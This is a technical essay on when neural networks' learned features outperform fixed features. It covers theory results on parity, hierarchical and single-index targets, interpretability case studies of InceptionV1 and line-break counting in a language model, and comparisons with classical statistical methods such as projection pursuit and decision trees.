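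*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to give a condition under which depth helps. It studies a simplified form of training in which the weights start very small and the layers are trained one at a time. Each layer picks out the directions in the current representation whose value, or squared value, correlates most strongly with the answer. A feature becomes learnable when this correlation rises above the random noise in the sample. Depth helps when each intermediate feature is learnable in this way, given the features already learned.

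When bits are written as ±1, the exclusive-or of two bits passes this test because (x₁ + x₂)² equals 2 + 2x₁x₂, and the product x₁x₂ encodes the exclusive-or. Eight-bit parity fails because no weighted sum of the bits has a square that correlates with it. The simplified procedure was better than layer-by-layer gradient descent at telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs when there were few examples and few training steps. The procedure is a model of early training, and Dandi and colleagues don't propose it as a replacement for actual training.

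Ren and colleagues prove a result for a variant of parity in which the intermediate products also contribute to the target. For eight bits written as ±1, the target is the sum of the products of the four neighbouring pairs, the products of the two halves and the product of all eight bits, scaled so that each of these three levels accounts for a third of the variance. The pair products correlate with the target, so the first layer can find them. The next layer multiplies them together and identifies which of the new products also correlate with the target.

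This matters more as the number of bits grows. With 64 bits there are again about 18 billion billion possible products, but the network tests at most 8,129 in each of seven layers, because it only combines inputs and products that it has already kept. Ren and colleagues prove that this training succeeds with a manageable number of examples. They also prove that no network with a fixed number of layers can approximate such targets well as the number of bits grows, provided that its activation functions are smooth and its weights stay within certain limits. (The one-layer parity network above is outside this theorem, since ReLU has a kink and the weights grow too fast.)

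The positive half of the proof covers an easier case, in which the network's layers have multiplication built in and training sets one weight at a time and deletes the small ones. Extending the result to ordinary training, where all layers are trained together, is still an open problem.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers training data that include the intermediate steps. Every example has a full list of labels. Some labels are simple functions of the input and others are simple functions of simpler labels, but the learning algorithm is not given information about which are which. A function is "simple" here if it is the sign of a low-degree polynomial. For parity, each example would include the answers to all seven exclusive-ors.

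The network in Daniely's theorem is a *residual network*, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. When trained one layer at a time, it learns every label, and the examples, neurons and computing time it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The theorem covers hierarchies so deep that no shallow network of reasonable size could compute them. Earlier results of this kind covered only depths that grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

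In the proof, training each layer amounts to fitting a linear classifier on random features of the previous layer's predictions, so within a layer only the final weights change. Those predictions are the result of earlier training, so stacking layers with fixed random features still produces learned features. A correct prediction may not be usable straight away, because its score can have the right sign and still vary a lot in size. The proof therefore uses several extra layers to push the score towards +1 or −1 before the next level of labels builds on it.

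Daniely's example is a person who labels pictures of cars and also marks the wheels, windows, dark areas and curves. In a simplified model of this labeling, Daniely proves that enough extra labels create a hierarchy that the network can learn. Daniely also suggests that the internet supplies such labels on a huge scale, from very simple to very complex, but leaves testing this to future work.

Daniely calls this supervision "extremely strong", and it is the assumption that matters most for interpretation. If people label the wheels, the wheel feature already has a name. In practice, a photograph of a car is usually labeled only "car", and whether gradient descent provably learns the hierarchy from that label alone is still an open question. The theorem also requires an unusual loss function and layer-by-layer training, although Daniely expects training all the layers together to work better.

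*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) drops the intermediate labels. The inputs are d independent random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution. The answer depends on about d^ε hidden features, each a random quadratic function of the inputs, where ε sets how fast the number of features grows with d. Another quadratic function combines these features into one number, and a final function turns that number into the answer. If the final function is linear, the answer is a fourth-degree polynomial in the inputs, and a kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn it.

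For every pair of quadratic columns, their procedure multiplies the two columns and the answer together, then averages the product over the examples. The dominant directions in the resulting table are its estimates of the hidden features. It then repeats the step on those estimates and fits the final curve. The procedure is predicted to need on the order of d^(2+ε) examples. For 100 inputs (d = 100) and ten hidden features (ε = ½), this means roughly 100,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

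For ε below ⅓, Tabanelli and colleagues prove bounds on how well the table matches the true features, and on the second stage when the first passes it the true features. It is still a conjecture that the procedure fully recovers the features by itself. Experiments with 80 to 140 inputs support the conjecture, since the error fell near the predicted number of examples even at ε = ½. The procedure does not use gradient descent, so the result shows what a stepwise method could gain from this structure but has not yet been linked to real network training.

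### Why a late feature has no short definition in the inputs

Working out what a neuron in the fourth layer of a trained network computes is harder than interpreting the loan regression, where each input has one coefficient. An input reaches the neuron along many paths, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

In a fully connected network, every neuron receives every activation from the layer before. If there are n neurons in each layer, a path from one input to one neuron in layer L passes through L − 1 earlier layers, with n choices in each. The number of paths is

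n^(L−1)

For n = 100 and L = 4, that is 100³, or one million, paths from a single input to a single neuron. In the parity tree, only eight paths run from x₁ to the output, because most possible connections have a weight of zero. Ordinary training rarely produces a network this sparse.

The difficulty is that the sum of a million products changes from one input to another. Computing the sum for any one input is easy for a computer. A path through ReLU neurons contributes only if every neuron on it is active, and the input determines which neurons are active. With 300 neurons in the first three layers, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, though most of them may never occur. Within one combination, the fourth-layer neuron's weighted sum is a linear formula with a coefficient for each input, but the next input to the network may activate other neurons and so have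 a different formula.

Parity shows how much the coefficients can change. Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the answer by 1 if an even number of the other bits are 1, and lowers it by 1 if an odd number are. The average effect of x₁ over all inputs is therefore zero, even though switching it always changes the answer.

The neuron can be defined in terms of the previous layer with just 100 weights and a bias, but this definition helps only if someone already knows what those 100 earlier neurons respond to.

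### A car detector in an image model

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain neurons in this way, one layer at a time. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They define a *circuit* as a set of features and the weights that connect them.

One neuron in a middle-to-late layer detects cars. Each neuron in this network receives activations from a small patch of the previous layer, with a separate weight for each position in the patch. The car neuron responds when earlier neurons detect wheels at the bottom of its patch and car windows at the top. This feature takes one sentence to describe in terms of earlier features, but a description in terms of pixels would be extremely complicated.

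People could be reading a description like this into the weights. Olah and colleagues tested such a description most thoroughly on neurons that detect curves, which the network builds mainly from simpler curve and line detectors. The positive weights form a curve. At each point along it, they connect to an earlier detector for a short piece of curve running in the same direction, while detectors for the opposite direction have negative weights. The researchers then used their explanation to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is good evidence that the explanation covers most of what the neuron does, although they report many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

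Training can also produce more structure than the task seems to require. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, running through three layers. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them into a detector that responds to heads facing either way. A cruder detector could have ignored the positions of the eyes and snout, and Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent produced the more structured arrangement.

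The car circuit becomes harder to follow in the next layer, which has no dedicated car detector. The network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so someone examining those neurons one by one could easily miss it. These examples also cover only a small sample of the neurons in InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 distinct ones, according to Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*.

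### Counting characters in a language model

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces a longer series of features built from earlier ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as a line break. Some of the text it trains on has lines of limited width, so it has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. Predicting whether the word will fit is harder than it looks, because the model receives each token as an identification number that doesn't include the token's length.

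The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability. To do this, it needs the number of characters on the current line, the width of earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word.

The model counts in its *attention heads*, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Five heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens since the last break by four, the average number of characters in a token, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Their combined estimate has an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match with the true count. Heads in the second layer build on this estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers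 together reach 0.97.

To see how the model stores the character count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Using a second model, the researchers extracted ten features, each active along a stretch of this curve. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and for most counts two features are active together. The model therefore represents this single quantity as a position on a curve, rather than in a single neuron or along a straight direction.

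The model stores the character count along a curve, which a simple linear regression would not reveal. A regression from the activations to the count has an R² of 0.985, but this only shows that someone can read the count off along a straight line. Storing 150 values on one line would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Bending the line into extra dimensions keeps the counts distinguishable without large activations.

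The curve also makes it easy to compare the character count with the line width. The width lies on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. One of them gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17, so it can't distinguish these cases alone, but several heads with different offsets can together.

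Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't, which is the kind of decision a regression makes. When the researchers applied a boundary derived from the averages to real text, it ranked a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

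Interventions support this account. Gurnee and colleagues took a 42-character line and replaced the six-dimensional part of its activations with the average values for other character counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting that part hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a break. They also found that some counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew those heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction, while most other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

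Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. They had first searched the activations directly for the quantities they expected, but made little progress because the model did not represent those quantities cleanly. The second model supplied a list of features, but dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on text with known line widths. A computer can calculate the right answer to this task for every token, which is rarely possible for the features that an inspector would most like to find.

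A later paper, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, compares several language models with public weights and finds that size alone does not determine how well they predict line breaks. Another, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, follows the curve's formation in a small language model trained on text of one fixed width. The curve appears abruptly, at about the time the model starts to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the part of the activations that will hold the curve has no effect early in training, but does increasing damage as the curve forms.

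## What learned features achieve that fixed ones cannot

A linear model on features chosen in advance is easier to inspect than a network, so it matters whether such a model could do the same work. For any single task that a network has already learned, a linear model could trivially match its predictions by using the network's output as the only feature. Eight-bit parity likewise needed only one feature once somebody had thought of the right product. The harder question is how many features a person must choose before knowing which task in a family the data will follow.

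### Counting the features a family needs

Theorists call a family of yes-or-no functions a *class*. The *dimension complexity* of a class is the smallest number p for which there are fixed features φ₁, …, φ_p such that every function h in the class can be written as

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_pφ_p(x))

where +1 means yes and −1 means no. The weights can differ from one function to the next, but the features cannot.

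There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, including exclusive-or. A linear rule on the four columns 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ can express any of them, but no set of three columns is enough. Three columns turn each of the four inputs into a list of three numbers, and any four such lists have a weighted sum equal to zero for some weights c₁ to c₄ that are not all zero. One of the 16 functions is +1 where the weight is positive and −1 where it is negative. If a linear rule on the three columns expressed this function, its four scores multiplied by c₁ to c₄ would add up to a positive number, but they have to add up to zero. The dimension complexity of this class, which is the smallest number of fixed columns that can express every function in it, is therefore four.

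It can be far larger for rules that are easy to state. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if two scores are both at least zero, s₁ from d columns about the applicant and s₂ from d columns about the property. Two hidden neurons are enough to express this rule, because

−ReLU(−s₁) − ReLU(−s₂)

is zero when both scores pass and negative otherwise. The weights inside s₁ and s₂ are unknown, and each choice of weights gives another function in the class. Bun and Juvekar (2026), in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, proved that the number of fixed features needed to cover all these functions grows exponentially with d. Their proof doesn't address whether gradient descent would find the two neurons. It does show that a class can need a huge number of fixed features even though each function in it has a short, readable description.

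Dimension complexity is a strict measure because it requires the linear rule to be right on every input. Bun and Juvekar also show that 2d + 1 features are enough if the rule may be wrong in up to a third of cases. Suppose the correct decision is to approve only when both scores pass, and compare three crude rules: approve if the first score passes, approve if the second score passes, and never approve. The first is wrong only when the first score passes and the second fails, the second only in the reverse case, and the third only when both pass. These situations never overlap, so at least one of the rules is wrong in no more than a third of cases. A bank would not accept that error rate, but much of an exponential gap can depend on requiring the rule to be exactly right.

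### Advantages on particular kinds of data

Most proofs that learned features help assume a particular distribution of inputs. The standard case is *sparse parity*, in which the learner must predict the parity of k out of d bits without being told which k. With 100 random bits and k = 3, there are 161,700 possible parity functions. Any two of them are uncorrelated when written as ±1, so p fixed features can explain, on average, at most a fraction p/161,700 of the variance of each, or about 0.6% with 1,000 features.

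A network doesn't need a feature for every candidate in advance, because it can adjust its neurons to respond to the relevant bits once it has data. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that gradient descent on a two-layer network needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 3 and d = 100, that is about 10,000. Fixed kernels need a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial in d and k, according to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025).

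In a *single-index model*, the answer depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, θ · x. The learner knows neither the direction θ nor the function applied to the sum. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, analyse this problem for independent, bell-shaped inputs. Their gradient-based method aligns the neurons of a two-layer network with θ, using on the order of d^(s/2) examples, or d if that is larger, where d is the number of inputs and s measures how hard the function makes it to find θ. For any polynomial, s is at most 2, so with 100 inputs a fourth-degree polynomial needs on the order of 100 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A kernel method would need on the order of 100 million, based on the earlier figure of d⁴ for fourth-degree polynomials.

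Some functions are harder to learn, such as u²e^(−u²), where u = θ · x. Here s is 4, and the method needs about d² examples. Chen and colleagues estimate that plain gradient descent on fresh batches would need about d³. Their method needs fewer because it alters the gradient and perturbs the weights, so a network's advantage depends on how it is trained as well as on its ability to change its features.

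### Parity is hard for gradient descent too

Learned features don't solve every problem that fixed ones can't. The number of fixed features a linear model needs to represent all parities of d bits (the class's dimension complexity) grows exponentially with d, and researchers believe that ordinary networks can't learn this class efficiently either. But Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, can find the parity quickly from the same data, because each example is a linear equation in even-and-odd arithmetic.

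Gradient descent has trouble because the candidates are uncorrelated. There are about 10²⁹ candidates when the target depends on 50 bits chosen at random from 100. The network's current output can correlate noticeably with only a tiny share of them, so for nearly all targets the average gradient is almost the same as it would be if the answers were coin tosses. Small rounding errors then wipe out the difference. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that training with large batches and limited precision fails when the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow with d.

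Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found a more general limit of this kind in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*. Under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent kernel, the fixed-feature model behind lazy training, does better than random guessing. If that is right, feature learning can greatly improve on a slight advantage over guessing, but it needs that advantage to start with.

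The parity of *all* the bits is a special case because there is only one such function, so the network has no others to distinguish it from. Abbe and colleagues proved that whether a two-layer network learns it depends on how the random starting weights are chosen. If each weight starts at +1 or −1, the network learns full parity in a number of steps polynomial in d, but if the weights are drawn from a bell curve and training uses one particular loss function, it does no better than guessing in that time.

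If a neuron's weights and inputs are all ±1, its weighted sum is d − 2q, where d is the number of inputs and q is the number of positions where weight and input differ. Whether q is odd or even gives the parity of the inputs, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. A hidden layer of such neurons therefore contains the information needed to compute the parity before training begins. Abbe and colleagues show that training only the output weights can be enough, so the network can succeed with fixed features. Weights drawn from a bell-shaped distribution give the positions unequal influence, so q can no longer be read from the sum.

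### An advantage under every distribution

The results for sparse parity and single-index models assume independent inputs, but the columns in medical or loan data rarely are. A learner is *distribution-free* if it succeeds whatever the distribution of inputs. For a while it was unclear whether learned features would keep any advantage under this demanding requirement. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed this as an open problem at COLT, the main conference on learning theory, in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* They asked whether a linear model can also learn anything that a reasonable network can learn by gradient descent under every distribution.

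Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, pose the precise version of this question. They ask whether a class that a network with S parameters can learn in T steps under every distribution must have dimension complexity at most a constant times T × S. An AI system they set to work on the problem proved that the answer is yes in some special cases. In one of them, no neuron can switch between active and inactive on any input during training. At most S^L random fixed features are then needed to do about as well as the trained network, where L is the number of layers. This case is close to lazy training, so a counterexample would probably need neurons whose responses change.

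Feldman and colleagues had also asked about *statistical-query* algorithms, which can only request averages instead of seeing individual examples. Such an algorithm might request the share of cases in which bit 3 is on and the answer is yes, and it receives each average with a small error. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) answered this half of the problem with a class that these algorithms learn much more efficiently than its dimension complexity would suggest.

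Each function in the class takes an input of m blocks of m² bits each. It attaches an "and" condition to every block, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off", and outputs yes if at least one block meets its condition. The learner knows where the blocks are but not what the conditions are. Patel builds on a 2010 theorem by Razborov and Sherstov to show that any set of fixed features for this class must contain at least 2^(Ω(m)) features, meaning 2 to the power of some constant times m.

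Patel's algorithm searches each block for the single condition that best predicts the answer. If yes and no are about equally common, at least one condition beats guessing by an amount on the order of 1/m. Boosting, a standard procedure, then combines many of these weak predictors into an accurate one. The number of queries grows roughly as 2^(m^(2/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. However, this procedure does not resemble the training of a network.

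*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class using a gradient-based method and similar resources. Each hidden neuron is connected to one block, which gives the network the grouping of the bits. The comparison is still fair because a person choosing fixed features could use the grouping too.

Training has two stages. The first updates the hidden layer once. For each example and each neuron, the procedure adds random noise to the neuron's bias while it computes the gradient, then removes it. Each hidden-layer weight then moves by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or does not change if its gradient is zero. The second stage freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights by ordinary gradient descent, which is a regression on the features from the first stage.

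### How one step makes a counter

An example affects a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on it. The added noise makes each neuron active on a random selection of examples, and the proof uses the few neurons that happen to be active on only a small group of examples whose answers are all yes.

For example, a block of four bits might have the condition "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off", and a neuron might be active on two examples in which the block reads 1010 and 1011. The network receives every bit together with its opposite, so "bit 3 on" and "bit 3 off" have separate weights. The training step adds 1 to the weight of every value that occurs in either example. "Bit 1 off", "bit 2 on" and "bit 3 off" occur in neither, so their weights do not change. After the step, the neuron's weighted sum is lower by 1 for each of these three values in a new input, apart from a slight shift due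 to the small starting weights.

| New block | Unfamiliar values | Change in weighted sum | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | none | 0 | yes |
| 1000 | bit 3 off | −1 | yes |
| 0010 | bit 1 off | −1 | no |
| 0110 | bit 1 off, bit 2 on | −2 | no |

The neuron now counts unfamiliar values. If every example in its group met the condition, any value that would break the condition is unfamiliar, so the neuron counts every violation. It also counts coincidences such as "bit 3 off", which is why 1000 and 0010 get the same count. More examples in the group would remove coincidences, but would also make the noise less likely to pick out exactly that group.

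The output layer handles the remaining coincidences by combining many counters. Their small starting weights, which are still random, can together imitate a polynomial that equals 1 when there are no violations and stays near 0 when there are between 1 and some cutoff r. Above r the polynomial can be far from 0, so the combination uses the counters to switch it off there. The polynomial's degree is about √r. Without counters, the cutoff would have to cover all m² possible violations, which would require a degree of about m and resources roughly exponential in m.

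Lowering r makes the polynomial cheaper but leaves less room for coincidences, so each counter needs a group of about m²/r examples. The number of neurons required for a few to get the right group grows exponentially in m²/r. The two costs balance when r is about m^(4/3), because √r and m²/r are then both m^(2/3). Barzilai's bound for the number of parameters times the number of examples, which measures the running time, is

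exp(O(m^(2/3) · log²(m/ε)))

where ε is the permitted error rate and O hides a constant factor. Since m^(2/3) grows more slowly than m, even with the logarithms, the number of fixed features eventually exceeds any polynomial in the network's running time. The answer to the question about networks is therefore no.

The network's advantage may appear only at very large m. If the hidden constants were all 1 and ε were 0.1, the network's bound would fall below 2^m only when m exceeded about 300 million. The true crossover may come much earlier, since the network's bound could be loose, but the theorem is about growth rates and doesn't predict a benefit at any practical size. The training is also unusual because it takes one noisy step and uses an enormous number of neurons, very few of which become useful. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent without the added noise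 could achieve the same result.

Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, proved that if a standard form of gradient descent learns a class of functions under every distribution, then a linear model on random features can approximate most functions in the class. The number of features is polynomial in the number of training steps, the number of parameters and the precision of the gradients. Their training procedure differs from Barzilai's, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to that network. But it suggests that the gap between learned and fixed features is largest when the linear model has to express every function in the class exactly, and may be much smaller when a good approximation to most of them is enough.

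Karchmer and Malach instead argue that networks owe much of their success to favourable data. This fits the evidence from sparse parity and single-index models, where the proofs that learned features have a large advantage rely on strong assumptions about the inputs.

### When learning features adds little

A network can change its features a great deal without predicting new data any better. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) separates the *strength* of feature learning, which is how far the hidden features move, from its *quality*. The paper measures quality as the error of the network's tangent kernel on new data minus the error of the trained network.

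Researchers trained networks on correct answers and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled answers contain nothing that could help with new cases, so a good measure of feature quality should differ between the two. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel changed by about the same amount either way. On an artificial task, the amount of change differed at first, but the difference disappeared when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, even though the error on new data hardly changed. A large change in a model's features during training is therefore weak evidence that the features are good.

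The same experiments show large benefits on suitable tasks. For *staircase functions*, sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ in which each term extends an earlier one, the networks beat their kernels by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the kernel performed about as well as the network until about 10,000 training images. The amount of data matters too, because a network needs enough examples to find useful features.

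Noise also limits the benefit. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* compares ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates to guard against noise, on the features before and after one gradient step. In this simple setting, the step multiplies every prediction by the same factor, which is at least 1. This undoes some of the shrinkage but amplifies noise along with the signal. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + γ. Let ρ measure how well that direction lines up with the correct answer, σ² the variance of the noise, and ψ the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. The proof guarantees an advantage for the new features when

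(1 + γψ)² / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³]

With one example for every five inputs (ψ = 0.2), the limits on the signal-to-noise ratio ρ²/σ² are as follows.

| γ | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.79 |

As γ grows, the upper limit rises indefinitely and the lower limit approaches 0.0625, so with a very dominant direction the only remaining requirement is that the data not be too noisy. Outside the window, the guarantee no longer holds, but the new features aren't necessarily worse. The networks have no nonlinear functions and are trained for only one step, so the numbers don't apply to ordinary networks, though the trade-off between signal and noise probably does, at least in small, noisy datasets.

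Much of the data that banks and hospitals use comes in tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. Neural networks have no general advantage on such data. Ensembles of decision trees, which add up the results of many short series of yes-or-no questions, remain strong competitors. But trees also build combinations of columns during fitting, so a tie between trees and networks doesn't show whether fixed features would have been enough. For someone trying to interpret the model, the relevant comparison is with a regression on well-chosen columns.

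Learned features improve accuracy most when the outcome depends on combinations of inputs that nobody can list in advance and there is enough data to find them. Photographs are the obvious case, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chizat and colleagues, ordinary networks clearly beat methods with fixed features. Learned features are likely to help little when the columns are already closely related to the outcome, an analyst can add the few important interactions by hand, or the data are too noisy to support a more elaborate model. This may well be true of loan records, and a bank can check by fitting both kinds of model and comparing their errors on new applicants.

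## Statistical methods that also construct features

Some statisticians regard machine learning as statistics under another name. Wasserman, in *Rise of the Machines*, calls the two fields "identical in intent" because both are about learning from data, and attributes their differences to history, conventions, emphasis and culture. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, counts machine learning as entirely part of statistics and entirely part of computer science. If they are right, the difficulty of interpreting a network might be an old problem that statisticians already know how to handle. Statisticians have long built features from data.

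### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known account of the divide is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which describes two cultures. Data modellers assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a weighted sum plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers, and complained that their conclusions described the model's mechanism instead of nature's.

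Breiman's distinction between data models and algorithmic methods is different from the one between fixed and learned features. He counts support vector machines as algorithmic. In one of his examples, the machine takes 30 columns, adds every product of up to four of them, and looks for a flat boundary among more than 40,000 features. A formula determines all of these features before fitting starts. Breiman's chlorine detector was a decision tree, which is also an algorithmic method. It chose among 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a chemical's mass spectrum, but people had designed those questions using what chemists knew about chlorine. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, is algorithmic too, but every tree starts from the original columns, so the forest has no layers. Factor analysis does construct features from data, but it is a data model in Breiman's sense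 because it starts with an equation for how the data arise.

Kass objects that Breiman combined an algorithmic approach to analysis with the separate idea of judging models by their predictions. Kass's definition of a statistical model is broad enough to include Y = f(x) + noise, where the form of f is estimated from the data, so a neural network can be a statistical model. He also warns that testing predictions on held-out data assumes that future cases will resemble that data, which is often untrue in science.

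In *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, Gelman (2021) instead distinguishes people who fit as much of the data's complexity as they can from people who want a simple, robust summary such as an average effect. Random forests and hierarchical Bayesian models (which estimate many related groups together) both belong to the first approach, although Breiman disliked Bayesian methods. Gelman adds that hierarchical Bayesian models can be hard to understand, as can random forests and deep learning.

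### Features built without the outcome

*Principal component analysis* replaces the columns with weighted sums of them. The first component is the sum with the largest variance among those whose squared weights add up to 1. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier components. If a bank rescales income and savings so that each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, the first component is (income + savings)/√2, with variance 1.8, and the second is (income − savings)/√2, with variance 0.2.

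An analyst might call the first component "wealth" and drop the second. But the procedure doesn't use data on who defaulted, so if the people who default are those with little saved for their income, the analyst has dropped the component that predicts default. A regression on components also can't fit any relationship that a regression on the original columns couldn't.

*Factor analysis* assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, produced the columns:

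x = Λf + noise

where f lists the factors and Λ is a table of weights. If scores in vocabulary, spelling and reading all depend heavily on one factor, a psychologist may call it verbal ability. The data don't settle the factors completely, though. Two uncorrelated factors of equal variance can give way to their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and with suitable changes to Λ the fit is exactly the same. Analysts usually choose the version that is easiest to name, so the ease of naming is partly their own doing.

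### Projection pursuit

Friedman and Stuetzle (1980), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, described a method that uses the outcome to construct its features. The model is

f(x) = S₁(α₁ · x) + S₂(α₂ · x) + … + S_M(α_M · x)

Each α is a direction, a list of weights on the columns, and each S is a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data. For a trial direction, the program plots the residuals against α · x, fits a smooth curve by local averaging, and measures the share of the remaining variance that the curve explains. It searches for the direction with the highest share, subtracts that curve from the residuals, and repeats the search. In Friedman and Stuetzle's examples, it stopped when the next term would have explained less than 10% of the remaining variance. After adding a term, it can also go back and readjust the earlier curves, which statisticians call *backfitting*.

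They tried the method on 200 artificial points where y was x₁x₂ plus noise. The first direction came out as (0.71, 0.70) and the second as (0.72, −0.69), and both curves were parabolas. The program had in effect found the identity

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

without anyone suggesting a product column. Exclusive-or needs only one term of this kind, since (x₁ − x₂)² gives the right answer for all four inputs.

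A network with one hidden layer has the same form as projection pursuit, with a × ReLU(w · x + b) in place of each S(α · x). Hwang, Li and colleagues describe the differences in *A Comparison of Projection Pursuit and Neural Network Regression Modeling*. The network's designer fixes the shape of the curve, and training adjusts all the weights together. Projection pursuit also estimates the shapes, and it fits the terms one at a time. On five artificial functions of two inputs, with 225 training points, the two methods were about equally accurate, but projection pursuit used fewer terms (three or five, compared with five or ten for the networks).

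Kunin and colleagues found that networks with tiny starting weights also add their neurons one after another. Statisticians therefore had a method very close to a small neural network by 1980, and its features were also hard to name.

One of Friedman and Stuetzle's examples used 213 air-pollution records from San Jose. They describe the main feature as temperature minus wind speed. Pollution was roughly constant when this was low and climbed steadily when it was high. The actual weights were 0.83 on wind speed, −0.55 on temperature and 0.10 on the afternoon wind direction. (The signs are the reverse of the description, but this doesn't matter because the curve can be flipped.) So the description is an approximation, though probably a good one. On 500 records from a particle physics experiment, the same program found nine terms, which explained over 99% of the variance. The third term gave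 some weight to all six variables, and Friedman and Stuetzle offer no name for it.

### Splines, trees and boosting

Adaptive splines, another of Friedman's methods, stay closer to the original columns. Lee explains in *STATS 784 Lecture 5* that they use terms of the form max(0, x − t), which is a ReLU applied to a single column. The program chooses the column and the threshold t. In the loan data it might choose max(0, debt ratio − 40), the number of percentage points by which the debt ratio exceeds 40. It can then multiply this term by another, such as the number of missed payments beyond the first. New features build on earlier ones, but the earlier ones don't change, and each feature can be defined in one line.

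A *decision tree* might split the applicants at a debt ratio of 40%, then split the high-debt group by missed payments, and so on. Each final group, called a leaf, defines a feature that equals 1 for applicants who meet every condition leading to it and 0 for everyone else. The usual procedure picks the split that reduces the error most at each step. It handles exclusive-or poorly because no first split reduces the error, even though a second round of splits would remove it completely.

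Breiman gives single trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He once showed Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases, and heard one of them say that its split on a particular district confirmed a suspicion about the people there. He gives random forests, which combine many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition dataset, the test error was 12.4% for a single tree and 3.4% for a forest. *Boosting* also combines many trees, but adds them one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Each leaf in a boosted model has a simple definition, but there can be thousands of leaves, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

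Trees do create features, since a leaf is a quantity that the model computes and uses. *Deep Forest* (Zhou and Feng, 2017) therefore goes too far when it argues that trees and boosting create no new features, on the grounds that they always work on the original columns. But in an ordinary forest or boosted model, no tree receives another tree's output as input.

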